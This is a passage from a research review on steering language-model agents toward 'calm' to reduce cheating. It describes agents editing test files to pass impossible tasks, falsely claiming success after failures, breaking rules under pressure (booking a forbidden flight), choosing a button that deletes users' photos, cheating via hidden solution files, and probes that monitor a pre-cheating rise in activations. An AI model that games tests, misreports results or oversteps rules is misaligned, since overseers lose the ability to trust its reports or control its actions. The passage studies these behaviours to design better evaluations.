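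### Tasks on which the agent has to notice a failure

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also gave the agent the original coding task, which had consistent tests. At −0.5 it solved the task in all 20 episodes. This is good evidence that the agent could still write working code, since a true success rate below about 84% would rarely produce that result. But it doesn't show whether the agent could recognise a failure, because an agent that always believed it had passed would get the same score.

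The point can be put as a formula. Let *f* be the probability that a submission fails, and *m* the probability that the agent takes a failed submission for a successful one. If submissions are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such mistake in *n* submissions is

1 − (1 − fm)ⁿ

When *f* is zero, the result is zero however large *m* and *n* are, so adding more easy tasks doesn't help. If the agent misreads one failure in ten, twenty submissions that all fail would expose the fault 88% of the time, but if only a tenth of them failed, the chance would drop to 18%. A check on calming steering therefore has to include tasks where honest attempts fail and a good outcome depends on noticing the failure. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues recommend the same for any method that targets distress-like states.

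Impossible tasks meet this requirement, and so do solvable tasks that take several failed attempts. An advantage of the solvable tasks is that an agent that doesn't notice failure would also succeed less often, because it would stop at its first broken fix. An agent that pursues its goal less strongly would fail them too, but it would say that it had given up.

Researchers can also plant the failure in a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a steering experiment in which a code-execution tool returns corrupted results. The experiment measures the model's accuracy and how often it adopts the bad result. Steering starts only after the tool returns its first result. GPT-OSS-20B reached that point on 77 of 100 problems, so the other 23 runs received no steering. Counting those runs as evidence that steering was harmless would understate any effect by almost a quarter.

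*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents are honest about a failed tool when their input states the failure, but mostly make up values when they have to infer it. The Qwen agent's error is severe by that standard, because the test output stated the failure outright. Weaker steering might leave an agent able to recognise a stated failure but not an implied one, so a test with only stated failures could put the safe limit on steering strength too high.

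### The dose at which a model breaks down

The limit of about −0.25 applies to one direction at one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. *The Pain Axis*, first released in September 2026, shows how much such limits vary. It tested 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, adding a "pain" direction while each model continued neutral prompts, such as a sentence about putting receipts in a drawer followed by "I feel:". Each model's steering layer was chosen so that one unit of the vector was about 0.6 times as long as the residual stream, which makes doses roughly comparable across models.

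As the dose rose, the output went through the same stages in every model. At half a unit, the models wrote of being trapped or suffocating. At intermediate doses they called themselves worthless or a failure, and at the highest doses most of them produced repetition or nonsense. Some models reached that point at one unit and others only at two or three, although the doses were meant to be comparable across models. Subtracting the distress-like direction produced a mix of calm, relaxed statements and concerned, alarmed ones, so it did not reliably make the output calm.

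Steering changed behaviour in an interpretable way over an even narrower range. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to engage with questions about its own state, then offered it a choice between a button that deleted the user's photos and one that did nothing. At half a unit of steering, most choices of this kind stayed close to the unsteered ones. At one unit, the model chose to delete the photos 75% of the time. At one and a half units, the rate depended on the order of the buttons. It was 40% when the harmful button came first and 71% when it came second. The average of about 56% would look like a partial return to good behaviour. None of the answers was malformed.

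Even the working dose of one unit caused a problem that didn't show up in factual questions. The model answered 138 of 200 correctly, against 137 without steering. But when the experimenters asked separately which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of the prompts, which the unsteered model never did.

For each of their seven models, Berg and Kaiser looked for the strongest dose of a pleasant-versus-unpleasant direction at which at least 75% of the replies were coherent and the text still shifted as intended. This limit ranged from 0.15 of the residual stream's typical length in Gemma-3-27B to 0.70 in Mistral-Small-24B, and was 0.30 in four of the seven models. Their automatic screen rejected very short replies, heavy repetition and a small vocabulary. The Qwen agent's explanation of the F would have passed,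 so the limit shows where text stops being fluent, and an agent may stop noticing failure at a much lower dose. Even within their limits, Gemma and Mistral repeated earlier passages less accurately as the dose rose.

The problem also depends on the sign of the dose. At +0.5, about 20% of requests to Qwen3.6-27B ran past the time limit. GPT-OSS-20B was far more sensitive. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that adding task badness at only 0.05 increased the IFEval prompts where its reasoning never finished from 84 to 147 out of 541. They consider doses between -0.25 and +0.25 usable in Qwen.

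A dose that works in one model is a poor guide to the right dose for another, so researchers have to measure the usable range for each model and direction. They should also measure it at the layer they intend to steer. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, *The Pain Axis* chose the dose at layer 60 but steered at layer 46.

### Scoring calm and blindness at every dose

To tell whether steering calms the agent or stops it from noticing failure, a test would sort every run into one of four outcomes: the agent cheated, reported failure honestly, falsely claimed success, or broke down. If steering calms the agent, honest reports should rise by about as much as cheating falls. False claims should rise instead if the agent has stopped noticing failure. Between −0.25 and −0.375, the Qwen agent went from nearly always naming the contradiction to naming it about half the time, so the doses in that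 interval are the most important to test. A dose is too strong once false claims exceed the unsteered rate, even if cheating is still falling.

The test would need tasks made impossible by contradictory requirements, hard tasks that the agent can solve after several failures, and easy tasks that it passes on the first try. An agent that called every result a failure would look honest on the impossible tasks, and only the easy tasks would show that it could no longer tell failure from success.

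The rate of false success claims also needs to be measured without steering, because ordinary agents make them too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In the domains where only the agent could act, it falsely claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs. In a telecom domain where the customer could also act, the figure was 3%. A steered agent that falsely claimed success in 40% of its failed runs would therefore be unremarkable in the agent-only domains but badly impaired in the telecom domain.

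Judge models are a poor way to count these claims. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none of the judges that Advani tried scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, largely because they treated confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple detector based on word frequencies scored 0.83. Claims are easier to score on impossible coding tasks, because an honest submission can't pass and the test program's output shows whether it did.

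A run with no cheating or false claims can still mislead evaluators if the agent has reinterpreted the task. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* steered Qwen3.6-27B strongly towards "a human will evaluate your answer", and the model played fairly against a chess engine that it could have beaten by tampering with the game files. But it often redescribed the game as a test of honesty or a chance to learn from the engine, which the paper says makes the result hard to interpret. Evaluators could catch such cases by asking the agent after each run what it was supposed to achieve.

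How safe we can show a dose to be depends on the number of runs. If none of *n* runs contains a false claim, the true rate of runs with false claims could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 20 runs, that limit is 15%. Lowering it to 3% takes 100 runs without a false claim at each dose.

To help locate the fault, a developer could give an unsteered copy of the model the finished transcript, with the steered agent's conclusions removed, and have it label each test as passed or failed. If the copy caught failures that the steered agent had missed, the fault would lie in the steering rather than in an ambiguous test report. The developer could then keep the copy running as a check on the steered agent, though this would require a second model to read everything the first one does.

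## Effects of calm steering on task competence

Calm steering could make an agent worse at legitimate work, even at doses where it still notices its failures. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues directly measured how calm affects competence in the small cybersecurity model described earlier. All three work for Alias Robotics, the company that makes the model, so they had an interest in finding gains.

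### Calm on guided security puzzles

The model has 4 billion parameters. The test has 40 security puzzles split into 171 guided subtasks, each with one exact answer. The agent gets one attempt at each subtask, with at most five steps. A campaign is one full pass through the test with one random seed, which fixes the randomness in the model's word choices. One percentage point is 1.71 subtasks, and the scores of unsteered campaigns have a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

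With calm added at layer 21 at a dose of 0.2, the model scored 6.4 points above the unsteered model in the first campaign, which used one seed. The average gain fell to 2.9 points over three seeds and 1.4 over five, and was 2.1 over ten, about a third of the first result. Luck can explain most of that first result, because the initial screen covered 29 steering conditions. Even if none had any effect, and scores followed a bell curve, the best would on average score about two standard deviations, or nearly 5 points, above the mean.

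The table shows the seven single directions that the researchers added at this layer and dose with ten seeds each.

| Direction added | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | +2.1 | −0.5 to +4.7 |
| Desperate | +2.0 | −0.3 to +4.3 |
| Serene | +1.6 | −0.5 to +3.7 |
| Patient | +0.4 | −1.5 to +2.4 |
| Docile (placebo) | −0.7 | −2.9 to +1.5 |
| Self-confident | −1.1 | −3.3 to +1.1 |
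| Vigilant | −1.2 | −3.6 to +1.1 |

The interval for calm includes zero, so these data don't show that calm helps. But a loss of more than about half a point is unlikely, and the unsteered model solves roughly 16% of the subtasks, so half a point is about 3% of its score. The true limit on the loss is probably a little worse, because the researchers chose to repeat calm after its lucky first campaign. If that campaign is among the ten, the other nine average about +1.6 points, with a lower limit near −1. The test could also detect a modest loss, since a blend of eight emotion directions, meant to imitate a proud and defiant hacker, lowered the score by 2.7 points, with an interval that excludes zero.

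If steering weakened goal pursuit, performance should drop most on hard tasks, but there is no sign of this. On puzzles where the unsteered model solved less than a tenth of the subtasks, the model solved 1.6 to 1.9 more subtasks when steered toward calm, serene or desperate. These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because puzzles chosen for the unsteered model's low scores will tend to have higher scores in any new set of campaigns.

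Steering toward desperation did about as well as steering toward calm, with a gain of 1.6 points on a new set of ten campaigns. The two directions have a cosine of −0.41, so calm's gain, if real, does not come simply from moving away from desperation. Subtracting desperation might affect competence differently, but these results do not measure that.

The strength and sign of the steering affected the task score more than the choice among calm, serene and desperate vectors. At layer 15, adding calm at a strength of 0.2 raised the score by 2.3 points, but at 0.4 the score fell below the unsteered one. Incoherence is a likely cause of that drop, since the model's text degraded at strengths above about 0.35. Subtracting calm lowered the score by 7.1 points at −0.2 and by 11.2 points, or 71% of the unsteered score, at −0.3.

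Let g(s) be the change in score at dose *s*. It has a part that reverses when the dose changes sign and a part that does not:

½[g(0.2) − g(−0.2)] = ½(2.3 + 7.1) = 4.7

½[g(0.2) + g(−0.2)] = ½(2.3 − 7.1) = −2.4

On this reading, calm itself adds nearly 5 points, but steering this strongly in either direction subtracts more than 2. That would explain why the net gain is small and disappears at higher strengths. The estimate is rough because the interval for the loss at −0.2 runs from −12.8 to −1.4.

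The loss of competence when researchers subtract calm also makes dose-response curves for cheating harder to interpret. On a solvable task, an agent that fails more often has more occasions to cheat, so cheating could rise even if calm does not directly influence the choice to cheat. The coding tests given to Sonnet 4.5 avoid this problem because no honest program could pass them.

This model therefore showed no loss of competence under moderate calm steering. But the researchers did not measure misconduct, so nobody knows whether the same vector at the same dose would make the model cheat less. The test is also a weak measure of persistence, because five steps leave the agent little room to give up early. The closest measure is how often the agent repeated a failed command word for word, which it did 11.7% of the time without steering and between 11.5% and 15.0% of the time with it.

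### Valence, arousal and dominance in a planning agent

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, studied how emotion affects separate stages of an agent's work. They used three scales: valence (pleasantness), arousal (activation) and, as an addition to those two, dominance (how much in control an emotion makes someone feel). Fear and anger, for example, are both unpleasant and high in arousal, but an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one.

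The researchers found features in a sparse autoencoder that responded to each scale, then used them to steer Qwen3-8B at levels from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral. Their agent had a planner, a decider that judged plans and chose the final answer, and an executor that carried out the steps. Its tasks were questions that take several steps of searching or analysis. The table's percentages are relative, so a gain of 16.7% would take a success rate from 30% to 35%.

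| Measure | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success, best level | −3 (16.0% above neutral) | +3 (16.7% above neutral) | +3 (28.0% above neutral) |
| Share of plans the agent could carry out | Best at −3 (33.2% above neutral) | Best at −3 (0.3% above neutral) | 79.8% higher at positive than at negative levels |
| How often the agent replanned | Least at +6 (23.2% below neutral) | Least at +3 (46.0% below neutral) | 37.6% lower at positive than at negative levels |
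| Benefit from replanning | Best at −3 | Best at −6 | Best at +3 |

Task success rose to a peak and then fell along all three emotion scales, so strong emotion of any kind reduced it. For valence and dominance, the gap in success between the best and worst levels was about 145% of the average success rate. If the average were 40%, the gap would be 58 percentage points.

Calm is more pleasant and lower in arousal than the levels at which the agent succeeded most. Sun and colleagues' results therefore predict that calm would make this agent somewhat less successful, unless it also increased dominance. Low arousal helped the agent benefit from replanning, but apparently not enough to raise overall success.

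Dominance might also explain why calm did better than docile on the security puzzles. Both words suggest low arousal, but docile also suggests having given up control, which calm usually doesn't. Nobody has measured the dominance of those two vectors, so this is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by steering with calm after removing its component along a dominance direction.

The evidence that emotion caused these changes is weaker for the agent than for the model's ordinary answers. When Sun and colleagues replaced the chosen features with random ones, the variation in accuracy along the valence scale fell from 34.1% to 3.4%, but they ran this control on logic questions, not on the agent. Their replication in GPT-OSS-20B also covered only single answers.

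In their safety results, harmful, biased or made-up answers became 21.7% less likely at an arousal of −3 and 68.3% less likely at a dominance of +6. At that level of dominance, however, the model often replied only that it could not answer, so some of the improvement may come from refusals.

### Coherence and accuracy under steering

Results from other kinds of steering are less reassuring than those from the security puzzles. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitating Marie Curie. A judge model rated the coherence of the steered answers at 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same behaviour. The steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

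Those averages may overstate the damage at a reasonable steering strength. Bas and Novak tried a wide range of strengths, and both scores fell steadily as the strength rose, while the intended behaviour peaked at low to moderate strengths. They also used one model and steered only at layer 15. The results are encouraging for calm steering because steering expressed personality traits slightly better than prompting did (90.8 against 87.9) and did badly mainly on characters that require knowledge, such as public figures (51.4 against 89.1).

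Coherence and accuracy tend to fall together. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that selects sparse autoencoder features to match a written request. Compared with putting the request in the prompt, steering lowered accuracy on MMLU questions from 66% to 46% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 87% to 73% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The size of the drop depended heavily on the request. In the smaller model, accuracy was 61% with steering towards "concise" but only 33% with steering towards "emotional". Prompting for these styles did not reduce average accuracy, so the styles themselves were not the main cause of the drop.

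These numbers don't predict what a calm vector would do, because an emotional writing style differs from a calm internal state and Auto Steer changes several features at once. They are still a reason to compare steering with an instruction to stay calm, which is very easy to try. Researchers who recommend steering should show that it works better than the instruction.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods of changing behaviour in two Gemma models. They plotted how clearly the models' text expressed a concept against the average loss on eleven measures of side effects. No activation steering method made the models express the concept more clearly than prompting did without causing more side effects, and stronger effects generally came with more damage.

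Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tasks, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. Calm steering had a similar effect on the security puzzles, where scores appeared to rise slightly in one direction and clearly fell in the other. Yang and colleagues attribute such gains to overlap between concepts, so a small gain in competence does not necessarily result from reduced distress.

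They also found that a steering vector can keep working on unfamiliar prompts while its side effects get worse. In the smaller model, the method closest to the emotion-vector recipe, which takes a difference between averages, lowered relevance on a two-point scale by 0.27 with English prompts and by 0.61 with prompts in four other languages. The loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58, but the target concept was expressed as strongly as before. A capability check on familiar tasks could therefore miss losses that appear when an agent meets unusual input.

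### Forecasting side effects before steering

Researchers can't test a calm vector's effect on every behaviour, so they usually predict which behaviours it is likely to change by comparing vectors by cosine similarity, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. In measurements by Ong and colleagues, cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

One reason is that side effects are not symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both effects. As with refusal, a calm vector at right angles to a direction for persistence could therefore still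 change persistence.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the push through the model. They collect ordinary, unsteered text and fit a linear map W, which predicts activity at a later layer from activity at the steered layer. On the same text they train a probe rⱼ that estimates how strongly an answer shows behaviour *j*. The predicted effect of steering along vᵢ on behaviour *j* is proportional to

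(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive value means the behaviour is predicted to increase. For the 10% of side effects with the strongest predictions, the forecast got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast needed at most about 2,000 unsteered outputs per model, compared with roughly 128,000 steered outputs to measure all the effects directly.

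The forecast is less accurate about the size of effects. A simple ranking of behaviours by how much they respond to steering in general was better at identifying the largest effects. Developers could train probes for persistence, tool use and admitting failure, and use the forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first. They could not safely skip testing any behaviour on that basis, because roughly a quarter of the strongest forecasts were wrong.

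### Methods that limit side effects

Ordinary steering pushes every token, including those where the agent is already calm. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steer only where the reading along a direction is too low. For a unit direction v, a threshold *m* and a target reading *t*, their rule is

h ← h + (t − v·h)v if v·h < m

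and otherwise h stays as it is. A variant sends a token with a low reading to the same distance on the other side of the threshold, so it barely moves tokens that are only just below it.

Herbster and colleagues tested both methods in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, steering towards honesty or compassion after a system prompt had told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. In Llama, uniform steering lowered scores on MMLU and on two sets of open-ended requests, even at the settings they judged best. The variant preserved these abilities best. The rule above also preserved them, except under honesty steering in Llama, where many neutral tokens fell near or below the threshold, so the method steered them too.

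A rule that steers an agent toward calm only when its calm reading drops should protect ordinary competence, because it would leave the agent alone during easy work. But the reading may drop most after a failed test, when the agent has to understand what went wrong. Steering could then seriously impair the agent at those moments even if its average score on ordinary tasks stayed good, so evaluators would have to score the steps after a failure separately.

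*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach. Of all the edits that bring the state equally close to the target direction, the method uses the one that least disturbs the directions most active in ordinary text.

### A capability check for agents

A capability check should use the same intervention as the misconduct test and apply it to the same tokens. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every dose when they steered only the last input token, because the model answered in a single pass and so was steered only once. When they steered every token, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. The steered and unsteered models should also have the same numerical precision. Compressing one Mistral model to 4 bits cut its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% without any steering,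 so comparing a compressed steered model with an uncompressed unsteered one would confuse the effects of compression and steering.

The tasks should resemble the agent's real work. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) surveys experiments on steering agents' tool use and finds that they mostly test a yes-or-no change, such as whether the agent calls a tool, or a swap between two tools. Testing an agent also requires long tasks with real tool results and failures for the agent to notice, since GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores showed little sign of the trouble in Qwen3.6-27B.

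Tests of competence should count tool calls separately. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that suppressing tool calls had mixed effects on mathematics problems, which a model can often solve without tools. Suppression did consistently more harm on questions about the current time or a user's intentions, which the model couldn't answer from memory. Steering towards more tool use didn't help overall, and it lowered answer quality in most settings. Tests should therefore include tasks that need tools and record whether the calls were useful, since the number of calls alone doesn't indicate competence.

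Evaluators should count broken runs as failures. Bhandari and Wade steered models towards shorter reasoning, but shortened it by only 12–30% before the models abruptly stopped producing usable answers. If evaluators average only the runs that finish, a steering strength just past such a limit may look efficient.

It is better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the actual loss is smaller than to report "no significant change", because a small test will rarely find one. Raj's limit works this way. It applies to the lower confidence bound on each benchmark's change, and researchers cannot choose a new dose in response to results on held-out tests. This approach takes many runs. If an agent succeeds half the time and steering has no effect, researchers would need about 1,240 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 points, with a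 one-sided error rate of 5%. Using the same tasks in both conditions can reduce that number, but 20 or 30 successful runs are far too few.

Finally, evaluators should compare interventions that have the same effect on misconduct, as Bhandari and Wade do for other behaviours. If s* is the dose of calm at which cheating falls by half, the cost of that improvement is

cost = honest success without steering − honest success at s*

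Researchers can measure the same loss of competence for a written instruction, a random vector and a "tired" vector, each at a strength that also halves cheating, if such a strength exists. If calm steering lowered task scores by 2 points and "tired" steering lowered them by 15, calm would be doing something more useful than slowing the agent down. If the written instruction halved cheating without lowering scores, there would be little reason to steer unless steering proved more robust.

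## Whether the effect lasts over long agent runs

Steering toward calm that halves cheating in a test could have a much smaller effect, or a larger one, over a session of several hundred turns. Several of the main experiments were short. Anthropic restarted Mythos Preview's sessions one step before the damage, and a blackmail run ends once the assistant has dealt with its emails. In a longer run, pressure can build up, the agent reads back what it wrote while steered, and small errors accumulate.

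### What changes after the first reply

Distress often takes several turns to appear. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles with no solution, rejected every answer, and had a judge model rate the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B averaged 1.5 on the first turn and 5.5 on the eighth, so a one-turn test would have missed most of the frustration. Outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, though, fewer than 1% of the eight-turn runs scored 5 or more, so calming steering may have less distress to reduce in those models.

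Distressed text in a model's context can also lead it to write more of the same. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer the calm reply in 280 pairs, which cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. But when the trained model continued replies that were already close to a breakdown, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. Jhaveri and colleagues found, however, that the original model's frustration fell almost to zero after a single neutral message from the user. An agent working alone for hours gets few such messages, so steering that starts late may have to counteract the distressed text the agent has already written.

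The same feedback could help if steering starts early. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes steering OLMo 3 7B at only the last token of the prompt. The model opened with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Steering only a short stretch at the start of a reply kept most of the effect of steering the whole reply, with less loss of general ability. An agent that begins calmly might likewise stay calm partly because its own calm text is in its context.

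An agent's errors can also lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the number of mistakes in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the number of earlier mistakes rose, and larger models were no less affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that this effect disappears when the models reason before they answer, as many agents now do. However, the task was only a dictionary lookup and a running sum, so it is unclear how well reasoning would prevent the effect in other tasks.

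Steering can also do more damage as a conversation goes on. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B over 20 turns, with steering settings tuned only on the first reply. Under ordinary additive steering, the share of replies that were both fluent and on target dropped from 36% on the first turn to 10% by the end, because the model got stuck in repetition loops. Under the paper's own method, the share dropped from 93% to 80%.

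Herbster and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. Under uniform steering towards compassion, the share of repeated four-token sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn nine. Their variant that barely changes the activations of tokens near the threshold stayed stable. None of these experiments steered along a calm direction, but they are a good reason not to choose a steering strength from the first reply and keep it for the whole run.

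### Violations per run and per turn

Violations accumulate over a run, as malformed tool calls do. If each turn carries an independent risk *h* of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in *n* turns is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three invented agents.

| Agent | Risk per turn | Turns | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2% | 50 | 64% |
| Steering halves the risk | 1% | 50 | 39% |
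| Steering makes the agent stop early | 2% | 10 | 18% |

Steering hasn't made any of the last agent's turns safer, even though that agent looks the safest. An evaluator who reported only the share of runs with a violation would recommend a vector that makes agents quit.

Halving the risk per turn also helps less on very long runs. Half the runs would contain a violation by turn 69 instead of turn 35, but by turn 200, 87% of steered runs would contain one, compared with 98% of unsteered runs. Evaluators should therefore report violations per turn, the number of turns completed, and how each run ended.

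Even violations per turn can mislead if the risk grows during a run. Suppose that it is 0.5% on each of the first 40 turns and 5% on each turn after that. Counting each run up to its first violation, 60-turn runs would average 1.5 violations per 100 turns. If steering did nothing except make the agent stop at turn 40, the average would fall to 0.5. The way around this is to compare agents at the same turn:

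hₜ = runs whose first violation comes at turn *t* / runs that reach turn *t* without one

The cheating rates and median turns for Qwen3.6-27B allow a rough version of this comparison. Nearly half of unsteered runs had cheated by turn 45, while about 20% of the runs with task badness subtracted at a dose of 0.25 had cheated by turn 62. If few runs ended earlier for other reasons, the average risk of cheating over those turns was about 1.5% per turn without steering and 0.35% with it. Shorter runs can't explain that difference, and the effect evidently lasted for dozens of turns.

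### The rise before a cheat in Qwen3.6-27B

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also tracked the task badness reading over unsteered runs. They aligned 48 cheating runs at the first edit to a test file, and 48 runs without cheating at the turn where cheating typically began.

In the ten turns before the edit, the reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the residual stream's length in the cheating runs, but by only 0.2 percentage points in the others. In the cheating runs, it peaked at 6.5% on the turn after the edit, while the model was reasoning about changing files it had been told to leave alone. By the last three turns it had dropped to 0.8%, close to its level on the solvable version of the task. Runs without cheating were still at 5.6% at their final submission, so the pressure went away only when the agent cheated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that training which rewards such cheats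 could make pressure more likely to lead to cheating.

No fixed level separated the runs with cheating from those without, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which others cheated. The change within a run was more informative. In 85% of the cheating runs, the reading was higher in the three turns before the edit than ten to twenty turns earlier. This rise scored 0.77 at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance. Readings for "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" fell over the same period.

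A live monitor would probably do worse than 0.77 suggests. The researchers compared runs using one turn from each, and they chose that turn knowing when the cheating had happened. A monitor has to check every turn, and each check could raise a false alarm.

The natural rise of 2.3 points is also small compared with the main steering dose of 25 points. Steering that only cancelled the rise might therefore achieve very little. If the dose-response curve kept the same slope at small doses, subtracting 2.3 points would lower cheating only from 97% to about 96%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since steering at a single layer is probably a poor imitation of a state that builds up across many layers.

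The pattern is less clear in the other two models. Gemma-4-31B showed a similar but weaker separation on its impossible coding task. On CheatBench, most of Gemma's cheating runs opened the competitor's document after one rejection or none, which left little time for pressure to build. In GPT-OSS-20B, cheating runs and honest failures on the competitive programming problems were both high throughout.

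### Raising the pressure without steering

If pressure drives misconduct, adding pressure through the task should have the opposite effect to calming. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested this by adding strict rules to three agent benchmarks and a medical scenario, and setting tasks that the rules made difficult or impossible. In one task, the user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but the agent is not allowed to book flights. The table shows the average share of rules followed at each step and the share of runs that succeeded.

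| Model | Rules followed, low to high pressure | Success, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% to 32% | 13% to 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% to 33% | 12% to 12% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% to 40% | 48% to 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% to 47% | 66% to 59% |
| GPT-4o | 71% to 55% | 61% to 69% |

Every model followed fewer rules under pressure. GPT-4o also succeeded more often, which is possible because a run that reaches the goal by breaking a rule counts as a success.

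In the Tokyo case, the agent looked for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, tried alternatives, and then booked a flight as an exception. Without the urgency, the agent reached the same dead end and politely refused. This is consistent with a gradual build-up, but it is only one transcript. In the main experiment, the conflict was part of the task from the start, so the averages don't show how rule-following changed from turn to turn.

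Jiang and Tang extended some travel-planning runs beyond fifty steps, and rule-following fell in those runs too. But a long context can also make a model lose track of its rules, and calming wouldn't fix that. Jiang and Tang think this forgetting explains most of Qwen3-8B's failures.

Shielding the agent's planner from urgent messages and failed attempts reduced Gemini's drop from 22 points to 13, but GPT-4o's only from 17 to 15. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations didn't help.

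*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) reports matching figures from the same benchmarks, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The later paper adds a theory that defines pressure as the work still needed divided by the resources left, multiplied by a factor for the user's urgency. The equations are conceptual and nobody has fitted them to data, but they imply that the risk should rise steeply as an agent runs out of steps.

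*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse. Ten models went through 16 dilemmas, 25 times each, with a second model simulating the environment. On each turn the agent chose from three acceptable and three harmful actions, and one acceptable action and one harmful action ended the run. Depending on the model, 22% to 98% of runs ended with the harmful action, and the share exceeded 65% in eight of the ten models. Most runs ended within five turns. After about turn six, the remaining runs mostly stalled, and from turn 10 to turn 15 a harmless action that left the dilemma unresolved made up 50–65% of the agents' choices.

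Wang and colleagues interpret the stalling as a change of strategy by an agent caught between helping and obeying, but selection could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose 80 of 100 runs have a 40% risk of a violation on every turn, the other 20 have none, and a violation ends the run. The average risk would fall from 32% on the first turn to below 10% by turn six, when only about 6 of the risky runs would be left, even though no agent had changed its behaviour. The early peak may also reflect the menu, which offered harmful actions from the first turn, whereas the agent in the Tokyo case had to find out that nothing else would work.

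The agents' violation rate fell from 88% to 70% when the possible losses rose from minor fines to threats to life. The rate was 64% when the environment firmly rejected harmful actions, compared with 99% when it gave only mild warnings. So the kind of action rejected matters, since in the Qwen and Gemma experiments honest work was rejected and more cheating followed.

Words alone seem to create little pressure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models three puzzles that they could cheat on by reading a solution hidden in a nearby file or exploiting a bug. Some prompts only told the agent to win, others promised reward or punishment, and others said that it would be replaced if it failed. The wording had only a marginal effect on cheating, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under more stress. With 30 runs per model at each stress level, the standard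 error of a difference between levels can reach 13 percentage points, so the study could have missed moderate effects in a single model.

Harder puzzles raised cheating in most models and games. Pressure from repeated failure could explain this, but so could the fact that a shortcut is worth more when the honest route is less likely to work.

Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The first cheat often came only after several games, and an agent that had cheated once almost always did so again. The agent probably repeated the cheat because it now knew where the answer was. If pressure drove cheating and cheating relieved pressure, one cheat should have made the next less likely, at least for a while. Preventing the first violation therefore matters most in a long run, and steering that begins after it may have little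 pressure left to relieve.

### The longest tests so far

Nobody appears to have published a test of calming steering over runs of several hours or hundreds of turns. The Qwen3.6-27B experiment comes closest, with steered runs that lasted past turn 60. Meek and colleagues built their cheating direction from runs of up to 120 turns, which took about three hours each on one GPU, but they did not steer along a calm direction.

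Meek and colleagues expect written rules to be fragile partly because of compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Compaction could also make oversteering worse. An agent that mistook a failed test for a pass would record the pass in its summary, and would no longer have the original output to check.

### A test over hundreds of turns

To settle whether the effect lasts, a test would need the same mix of tasks as a test for unnoticed failure, some impossible and some hard but solvable, with enough work to last an agent at least 200 turns. The agent should always be able to stop and report. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that an evaluation of a fresh model covers only one of the states the model might be in. Half the episodes could therefore begin after a series of rejected attempts.

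The conditions would need to separate the vector from its timing.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No steering | Gives the risk at each turn |
| Calm added on every turn | Tests constant calming |
| Task badness subtracted on every turn | Tests the other kind of calming |
| Calm added only when a probe rises | Tests steering on demand |
| Random vectors added at the same moments | Tests whether calm matters |
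| Calm added equally often at random moments | Tests whether the timing matters |
| A written instruction to stay calm | Gives the cheapest alternative |

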